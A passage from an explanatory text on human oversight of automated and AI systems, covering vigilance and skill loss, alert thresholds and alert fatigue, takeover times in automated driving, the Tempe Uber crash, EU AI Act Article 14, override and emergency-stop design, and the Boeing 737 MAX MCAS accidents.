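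Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

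The operator also has trouble judging whether the system is right. A computer can consider more factors than she can, and faster, so she can only check whether its decisions look acceptable overall. If her employer installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, she has no obvious standard to check its decisions against.

A supervisor who has to take over may not know enough about what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over within seconds knows only what she can read off the screen.

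Taking over from an automated system also requires practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. After years of only monitoring, she may have lost that skill and overshoot, and when the process swings she can't easily tell whether the plant or her own handling is at fault. Yet takeovers tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

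She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator time. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

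Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a robot with a worn wheel may steer slightly left to keep going straight. The system should therefore report unusual corrections as well as unusual results. But she warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Airport scanners that insert fake weapon images reduce this risk by immediately telling screeners that the weapon was fake.

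### What happens when the automation fails

Bainbridge's paper presented little data, and later researchers tested parts of its argument. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The participants had different amounts of control, and the system failed at some point.

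Participants with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Under full automation, people still perceived the basic facts but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. An eye tracker might therefore show a supervisor looking at all the right screens even when she doesn't understand them.

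Which part of the task the system takes over also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) put 30 people through a simulated control task with several automation failures. Having the computer carry out the chosen actions helped most while the automation worked, but made recovery from failures worse. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar result for a flight task in which the computer always found and identified the target. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer released it.

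*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced operators' awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the system went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the warehouse, that would mean going from software that highlights a blocked aisle to software that decides on another route.

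Suppose full automation saves the warehouse two minutes of delay an hour but adds 20 minutes to each recovery from a failure. With one failure in a 40-hour week, the company saves 80 minutes and loses 20. Full automation is the sensible choice if delays are the only concern, but it may not be if a slow recovery could leave someone injured under a robot. A more reliable system fails less often but gives its supervisor less reason to pay attention. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*.

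Eighteen experiments are a small basis for a general law, so these findings may not apply to every workplace. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, report that models of this kind were of little use in predicting performance there. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies of partly automated driving found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but others did not. The company should therefore rehearse failures with its own staff before it relies on them to recover.

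### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. For example, clicking a spot on a warehouse map might turn a camera in one mode and send a robot to that spot in another. A supervisor who has lost track of the mode can give the wrong instruction without realizing it.

An Airbus A320 crashed during its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Endsley describes the suspected error as entering a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses nearly 900 feet a minute, so the error would have made the aircraft descend almost four times as fast as the pilots intended.

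A system can also change mode by itself. An autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. Barshi (2024) writes that airlines put great effort into teaching pilots these sequences so they can supervise the automation, but that the training doesn't always work. Designers can make supervision easier by using fewer modes, displaying the current mode next to the control it affects, and showing units with every number. When the system changes mode by itself, the display should also show why.

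### Loss of skill among colonoscopists

A study in Poland suggests that people's performance without AI can decline within months of starting to use it. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Software that points out suspicious growths raises this rate in trials, but Budzyń et al. (2025) studied how doctors who use it regularly perform without it.

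Four centres started using AI routinely in colonoscopies in late 2021. Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after this change, between September 2021 and March 2022. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before the change (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after it (22.4 per cent).

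The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the true effect could be small or very large. In an analysis that also adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the doctors had started using AI.

The study was observational, a limit that the researchers stressed, according to Scimex. Its main result compares patients seen before and after the AI software arrived. The centres randomly assigned the later patients to colonoscopies with or without the software, but this doesn't make them comparable with the earlier patients. Busier schedules or different reasons for referral could explain part of the fall. A group of similar centres that never adopted AI would have helped to rule this out.

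The figures also can't separate lost skill from reduced effort. Romańczyk, who led the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly responsible. A doctor used to having software point out growths may search less thoroughly when it is off. A reminder might fix that, whereas lost skill would take practice to regain.

The overall effect on patients depends on how often doctors work without the software. If the software raised the detection rate by six percentage points when it was on, and relying on it lowered the rate by six points when it was off, a centre would raise its overall detection rate by using it in more than half of its procedures. These doctors still handled the instrument themselves every day. A warehouse supervisor who never steers a robot gets no such practice, so her skills could fade further.

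### What the interface should show

A supervisor can regain some awareness from a good display. The following example shows what the dashboard might say when robot 12 stops:

> Robot 12 is in automatic mode and has stopped in aisle 7. It is taking order 4031 to bay 4. Something is blocking the aisle, probably a pallet (70% confidence). In 30 seconds the robot will turn back and use aisle 6, which will delay the order by two minutes. Its sensors do not reliably detect people who are kneeling or lying on the floor.

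The message gives the robot's state and mode, its goal, the reason it stopped, the system's confidence, the next step and a limit of the system's competence. The state supports perception, the goal and reason support comprehension, and the next step supports projection. The limit may be the most valuable part, because it gives the supervisor a reason to check the camera for an injured colleague before the robot moves. The 70 per cent confidence figure helps only if the system is right in about 70 per cent of the cases in which it displays that figure.

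Several experiments have varied how much a display tells supervisors about the software. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had participants manage unmanned vehicles with software that recommended plans. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. One version of the display gave basic information about the plans, another added the software's reasoning, and a third also included its uncertainty. Participants performed better and trusted the software more as the display showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

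More trust in an automated system isn't always better. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers use a simulated automated car in snow, and gave some of them a display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. These drivers trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. The display seems to have helped them judge when they could safely look away. This is useful if the car estimates its uncertainty accurately, but otherwise drivers could look away at dangerous moments.

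Extra information can also do harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy using route suggestions that were wrong about a third of the time. Participants who saw the reasons for the suggestions were better at rejecting wrong ones than participants who saw no reasons. But when the researchers added more detail to the reasons, participants accepted more wrong suggestions. In the experiment on New York flat prices, extra detail also made people worse at spotting large mistakes.

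The difference probably depends on whether the information helps answer the supervisor's question at that moment. If she reads "Probably a pallet", she knows what to look for on the camera, but if she gets a list of 40 sensor readings, she has to work out what matters. A designer could show the six items in a few lines, show the readings only when the supervisor clicks for them, and compare versions by how many planted faults supervisors find.

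### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty once its postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The features in the table are suggestions, because the act doesn't prescribe specific displays.

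| What the supervisor must be able to do | Interface feature that would help |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Current state and mode next to normal values, with a warning when conditions exceed the system's limits |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A record of recent errors, including ones the supervisor missed |
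| Interpret its output correctly | Reasons, units and tested confidence figures |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The planned next step, with a control to reject it |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control and confirmation that the system has halted safely |

Normal values belong in the first row because Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark. The supervisor learns little from "14 robots waiting" unless she knows that three is usual at this hour. The second row is the hardest to satisfy with a display. She will soon stop noticing a permanent banner that warns against overreliance, but a list of faults she missed last week gives her a specific reason for doubt.

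For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

A provider can comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by making it possible for a supervisor to notice faults. The article doesn't set a detection rate that supervisors must reach, limit the length of their shifts or require regular practice. A tired supervisor may miss a fault even when a good display shows it, so organisations have to manage fatigue and keep supervisors in practice through training and job design.

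### Oversight as skilled work

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She described pure monitoring as one of the worst kinds of job, since it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives no chance to acquire the skills it requires.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which people overseeing an AI system readily fell back on the work they used to do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to oversee a system that had graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored.

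The participants then designed interfaces they would rather use. They wanted variety, so they grouped unusual and borderline answers instead of going through the tests in order. One participant had found it satisfying to look for students who were about to fail because of a grading error. The participants also wanted feedback. The researchers suggest showing how many errors a supervisor has found or how many students passed because of her work, but warn that a count of tests she hasn't checked could lead her to go back to checking every test.

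Participants disagreed more about authority. They wanted control over how they worked, but some noticed that a button for accepting each grade drew them back into grading. Two groups left the button out, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Another idea was for the supervisor to ask the AI system to regrade a test instead of changing the mark herself. Some participants also wanted the AI to appear as a colleague they could talk to. The researchers think this might make the work less lonely but also make supervisors less critical.

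These preferences come from 12 people aged 20 to 32 after a short exercise, and nobody measured whether their designs would catch more errors. Grading also leaves time to think, while the warehouse supervisor may have to steer a robot away from an injured person and needs to have done it before. Taking away her direct control could therefore be a mistake. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift would give her practice and make the job more varied.

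## Deciding when to alert a person

A warehouse supervisor can't watch every robot at once, so software has to alert her when one needs attention. If it alerts her too rarely, problems go unnoticed, and if it alerts her too often, she stops checking. The developer therefore has to choose how likely a problem must be before the software sends an alert.

### The alert threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a stopped robot has a problem that needs a person. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, such as a few minutes of the supervisor's time, and C_M the cost of a missed problem. If the system alerts her, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. Alerting her is cheaper when

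p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Adding p × C_F to both sides and dividing by C_F + C_M gives the threshold:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing a problem is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert the person whenever the probability of a problem is above 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, for example, counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.98 units from an alert and 1.98 from silence. For a low battery, where a miss might be only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20 per cent. If a developer used one threshold for everything, the system would send too many alerts about batteries or too few about injured colleagues.

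The rule works only if the software's estimates are about right, as with the confidence figure on the warehouse dashboard. It also assumes that the supervisor acts on every alert in time. If she acts on only a share r of the real ones, a real alert prevents r × C_M of harm on average, and the threshold becomes C_F / (C_F + r × C_M). When r is one half, the threshold in the first example rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. When an alert comes too late for anyone to act, r is zero and no probability is high enough to justify sending it.

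### Rare problems and alert fatigue

Most alerts about rare problems are false, even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 95 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound cases. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 cases.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alert | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
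| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, about 1.9 per cent, are real. Catching every fault would raise this share only to 2.0 per cent. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 16 per cent, because nearly all the alerts come from cases with no fault.

The detector can still be worth having. With the same costs of 1 and 99, the 100 faults would cost 9,900 if nobody caught any. With the detector, the 4,995 false alarms and five missed faults cost 5,490. But this calculation again assumes that the supervisor acts on every real alert. If she acts on only half of them and loses as much time to the false ones as before, the total is about 10,190, and the warehouse would do better without the detector.

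Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. Because of it, a false alarm does harm beyond the time spent on it. If every false alarm lowers the supervisor's chance of acting on a real alert by a hundredth of a percentage point, 4,995 of them halve that chance. Each one then adds about 0.94 to the loss from missed faults, so the developer should count a false alarm as a loss of 1.94 rather than 1 and set a higher threshold for alerts. The same problem affects AI agents that ask for permission before every action.

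### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have for years measured how people respond to alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact with another the patient takes, the software shows a warning, which the doctor can override. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such warnings for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode 92.2 per cent of them.

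They overrode 92.2 per cent of the warnings, but they may have followed the advice in most of those cases. The most common reason, given in 33 per cent of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended. In another 27.1 per cent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Their stated reasons don't prove that they did these things.

Many other overrides are sensible because the warning is trivial. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, reports that intensive care staff override about 90 per cent of interaction warnings, and that 84 per cent of these overrides seem appropriate. If both figures applied to the same 100 warnings, staff would accept 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14, so they would dismiss more warnings that mattered than they accepted.

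It is hard to tell how many of those 14 are due to alert fatigue. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (2021) says only that irrelevant alerts "are thought to" make people less sensitive to alerts in general. Other causes include poor visual design and conflicting drug databases, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Hospitals can't just switch the warnings off, though. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites research linking systems that support prescribing decisions to reductions in medication errors of up to 81 per cent.

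A better approach is to send fewer warnings. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned trial of this in Dutch intensive care units. Units switch to the new alerts one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so researchers can separate the effect of the switch from changes that happen everywhere over time. According to the German review, the trial included 9,887 patients, and doctors received only highly relevant warnings. Patients were given 12 to 14 per cent fewer high-risk drug combinations, and staff properly monitored more of the combinations they did give. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. Someone still has to decide which combinations are high-risk, and doctors lose the warnings about the rest.

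Doctors may also heed warnings more often when they are based on facts about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37 per cent. They overrode 30 per cent for the patients who break the drugs down most slowly and 39 per cent for the intermediate group, so they seem to have taken the greater risk more seriously.

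The patient's history made a much larger difference. Doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 warnings about patients whose records showed earlier use of such painkillers, but only 37 of 949 about other patients. A doctor may see little point in a warning about a drug the patient has already taken without trouble. Earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe at a new dose, but software could consider it when ranking warnings.

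Older trials also suggest that a few well-chosen alerts can change what people do. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (2013) reviewed five studies of alerts shown when pharmacies process prescriptions, and all five had positive results. In a randomised trial of alerts that combined prescriptions with laboratory results, 33 per cent of targeted drugs had an inappropriate dose with the alerts, compared with 49 per cent without them.

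### Takeover requests

A doctor can usually take a minute to read a warning, but a driver often has only seconds to respond to a takeover request, an automated vehicle's signal that the driver must resume control. Before acting, the driver has to notice the signal, look at the road, understand the situation, choose between braking and steering, and put their hands back on the wheel and a foot on the pedal.

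*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. A car at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

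A carmaker shouldn't treat the average of 2.72 seconds as the time every driver needs. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The figure also doesn't measure how well people drove once they had taken over. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them.

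Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average response times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 when they had seven. A driver who responds slowly may therefore have seen no reason to hurry. Fast responses aren't necessarily good. Another review concluded that less than seven seconds isn't enough for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and a third considered ten seconds adequate.

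The table shows how much some conditions changed average response times within studies. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average response time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
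| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The effect of traffic is uncertain. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter response times. Traffic gives drivers more to take in, but it may also make them hurry, and which effect is stronger could differ between experiments.

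### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

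| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
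| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The alert came when the car was less than four metres away, and even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' analysis took 0.69 seconds to respond. The r in the alert threshold was practically zero. The operator had already looked up, so the alert didn't even draw her attention to the road.

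The system recognised the emergency so late partly because it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movements each time it reclassified her. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's unit told investigators that it added the one-second delay to stop the car from making extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that didn't exist. That concern is reasonable for braking, because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. But an unnecessary sound does much less harm, so the threshold for sounding an alert should be lower. If a missed hazard is 99 times as harmful as a false sound, and a false emergency stop is 11 times as harmful, the car should sound an alert when the probability of a hazard is above 1 per cent and brake hard when it is above 10 per cent. Uber's system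 gave the operator no alert when the delay began.

Sounding the alert one second earlier would probably not have prevented the crash, since 1.2 seconds of warning is still less than half the average response time. An alert 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, might have made a large difference. An operator who took 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have slowed the car to roughly 15 mph, and the pedestrian would have had longer to get clear. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the system had classified her as a vehicle in the next lane, and an alert for every such object would have been unbearable. Still, the repeated changes of classification were a sign that the system had not reliably identified what was ahead, and it could have slowed the car in response.

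The NTSB found problems beyond the alert, and named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's unit had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to pay less attention when the car drives itself. The unit had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. After the crash, it made those features available again and changed its software to keep tracking an object after reclassifying it. It also set the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

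### The transition period in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Unlike the operator in Tempe, the driver may be doing something else, such as watching a film on the car's display. The regulation sets out what must happen when the system asks the driver to take over:

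- At the start, the driver must get a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Films and other activities on the car's displays stop, while the car keeps driving.
- Within four seconds, the request must become more urgent and include a warning that the driver can feel.
- If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it brings itself to a stop. This may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

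For an event that is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The system must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit, or earlier if it brakes more gently.

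If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, though the driver can still take over. Uber's system in Tempe relied on its operator to act in that situation.

The latest version of UN Regulation 157 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* took effect on 4 January 2023. The regulation was on a Council of the EU list of rules that a UN forum might amend at a June 2026 meeting, so carmakers should check for later changes. At that meeting, the forum adopted separate rules for fully automated vehicles, which officials expect to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation 185.

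### Comparing alert designs

Graded alerts let a system report possible problems early without treating each one as an emergency. For example, a warehouse dashboard might mark a slow robot in yellow, play a sound if it blocks an aisle, and sound an alarm if a person may be on the floor. This works only if the strongest signal stays rare. If managers keep raising the urgency level of their own concerns, the supervisor will soon hear the same alarm for late orders as for a person on the floor.

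Sound and touch reach someone who isn't looking at the screen, which probably explains why drivers gain 1.41 seconds. Sound also interrupts everyone nearby, so a vibrating wristband may be better in a room with several supervisors. Neither signal conveys much by itself, so a driver who feels the seat vibrate still has to look up to find out why.

Monitoring the driver allows a system to respond to inattention before there is a hazard. Under Regulation 157, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond to a warning about this for 15 seconds, the car must ask them to take over. But someone reading a phone also blinks and moves her head, so the operator in Tempe might have passed this test. The test suits drivers who are allowed to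 look away, but if someone's job is to watch the road, the system should check where she is looking. A camera in the Tempe car recorded the operator looking down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, but people watched the recording only afterwards, too late to prevent it.

Batching collects minor alerts and shows them together. If a supervisor gets 40 messages about low batteries in an eight-hour shift, an hourly list reduces 40 interruptions to eight. Each message then waits 30 minutes on average, which is fine for a battery with two hours of charge left but not for a blocked fire exit. The system can batch an alert only if the longest possible wait would do less harm than an interruption. Written notices about a loan or a benefit can wait longer, since nobody has to act on them within minutes.

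Alerting a second person helps when the first is busy, asleep or distracted. If each of two supervisors misses one alert in five, and their misses are unrelated, both miss one in 25. In practice they are often busy at the same time, so the figure would be higher. The system should call them in turn and make clear who should respond, because two people who get the same alert may each leave it to the other. Calling them in turn takes longer, so if each supervisor gets 30 seconds to answer, the first alert has to go out at least a minute before the last moment to act. A car on the road rarely has that long, and the second person would have to be in the car or already watching by video. Uber's self-driving unit used two operators per car before changing to one.

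### When nobody answers

When a system requests help and gets no answer, it should switch automatically to the fallback state that does the least harm. A fallback state is the condition a system enters when someone stops it or nobody responds. The system also has to send the alert early enough to leave time for the fallback, as Regulation 157 requires before a motorway exit.

If no one responds to an alert, the least harmful option depends on what the system is doing. A car can't safely switch itself off at 130 km/h, so under Regulation 157 it keeps driving while it asks the driver to take over, then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must not drive off again until someone in the car takes action. Robot 12 can't reliably detect people lying on the floor, so it should stay where it is if the supervisor doesn't answer. The system should then call someone else, because injuring a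 colleague would be worse than delaying an order.

Suppose a bank sends refusals after 24 hours unless an officer objects. It could hold any refusal that its software flags as doubtful until someone has looked at it, but it would need enough staff to clear the queue.

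## Controls for stopping, correcting and reversing

If a warehouse robot is about to run into a worker, the supervisor needs a button that stops it. A loan officer who finds a false entry in an applicant's file needs a way to change a decision the software has already made. Both need an override, a human act that stops, replaces or reverses what a system does or decides. The table lists seven kinds of override, with rough times.

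| Override | Example | Time it needs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A supervisor halts a robot | Seconds | Harm already done, and the unfinished task |
| Pause | A bank holds its refusals while it checks a doubtful data source | Minutes | Refusals already sent, and the delay for people still waiting |
| Veto within a delay | An officer withdraws a refusal before the software sends it at midnight | Hours | Mistakes that nobody spots before the deadline |
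| Edit an output | A radiologist corrects a machine-written report | Minutes | The same mistake in other reports |
| Take manual control | A driver takes the wheel | Seconds | A situation that nobody could recover from any more |
| Undo | A platform restores a deleted post | Minutes to months | What the person lost in the meantime |
| Switch to a non-automated process | A benefits agency decides claims by hand | Weeks, if it has to hire staff | Decisions already made |

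One problem often calls for several of these controls. Suppose the bank learns that a store card company has been recording payments wrongly for ten days, during which the bank sent 300 refusals a day. Pausing decisions prevents further mistakes but doesn't help the 3,000 people the bank has already refused. The bank also has to correct the company's entries and undo the refusals they caused, whether or not the applicants appeal.

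Pausing an automated system can itself cause harm. If a benefits agency pauses software that wrongly refuses some claims, it also delays payments to everyone the software would have approved. The agency could avoid this by pausing only the refusals.

### Six conditions for a working override

An override works only if it meets six conditions:

1. The person can find and reach the right control.
2. The person has the authority to use it.
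3. It takes effect before the harm does.
4. It takes priority over the automation.
5. It leaves the system in a safe fallback state.
6. The automation stays off until a person restarts it.

The Polish job centres whose managers forbade advisers to change the algorithm's result failed on authority.

Small design choices can determine whether an override is fast enough. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a colleague 8 metres away. The supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice and decide, half a second to click "stop" and another second to answer "Are you sure?". The signal takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. By then the robot has covered 7.4 metres, and it needs another metre to brake, so it hits the colleague. Without the confirmation question, it would stop 1.6 metres short. The same question is sensible on a button that withdraws 300 refusals, where a second's delay does no harm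 and a wrong click causes a lot of work.

### Emergency stops

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, includes several of these conditions as design rules. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, typically by pressing a red button on a yellow background. The stop takes priority over every other function in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the button by hand, and the reset alone must not restart it.

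Cutting the power at once might seem the safest way to stop a machine, but it isn't always. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- In category 0, the machine loses power immediately.
- In category 1, the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop and then loses it.
- In category 2, the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

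An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. If the warehouse robot brakes with its motor, it stops within a metre. If it has no other brake and the stop button cuts the power, only friction slows it. If friction slowed it by 0.2 metres per second each second, it would roll another 10 metres and hit the colleague even without the confirmation question. A crane that holds steel plates with an electromagnet could drop them on someone if its power failed.

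A controlled stop relies on the motor and its controls, so if those are faulty, the machine may never slow down. A designer can add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds whether or not the machine has stopped.

Similar problems arise in office software. If a benefits agency's payment system loses power halfway through a batch, staff may not be able to tell who has been paid. The system should complete or cancel the current payment before it stops. The AI Act requires a stop that leaves a high-risk system in a safe state, but the designer must work out what that state is. Even a well-designed stop needs a person to notice the danger in time. Under ISO 13850, a stop supplements guards and other safeguards and never replaces them.

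### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) is the main official account of how the pilots' controls worked.

Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines that tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS compensated by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to lower the nose. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again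 five seconds later.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The pilots raised it, and MCAS lowered it again. Later in the flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots didn't fully counter the last few movements. Their switches overrode MCAS for only a few seconds at a time because it kept switching itself back on. A machine that restarted like this after an emergency stop would breach ISO 13850.

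Two other switches, the cut-out switches on the stand between the pilots, would have kept MCAS off by disconnecting the motor that moves the stabiliser. A different crew had used them on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault. The captain cut the motor off, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and cut it off again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

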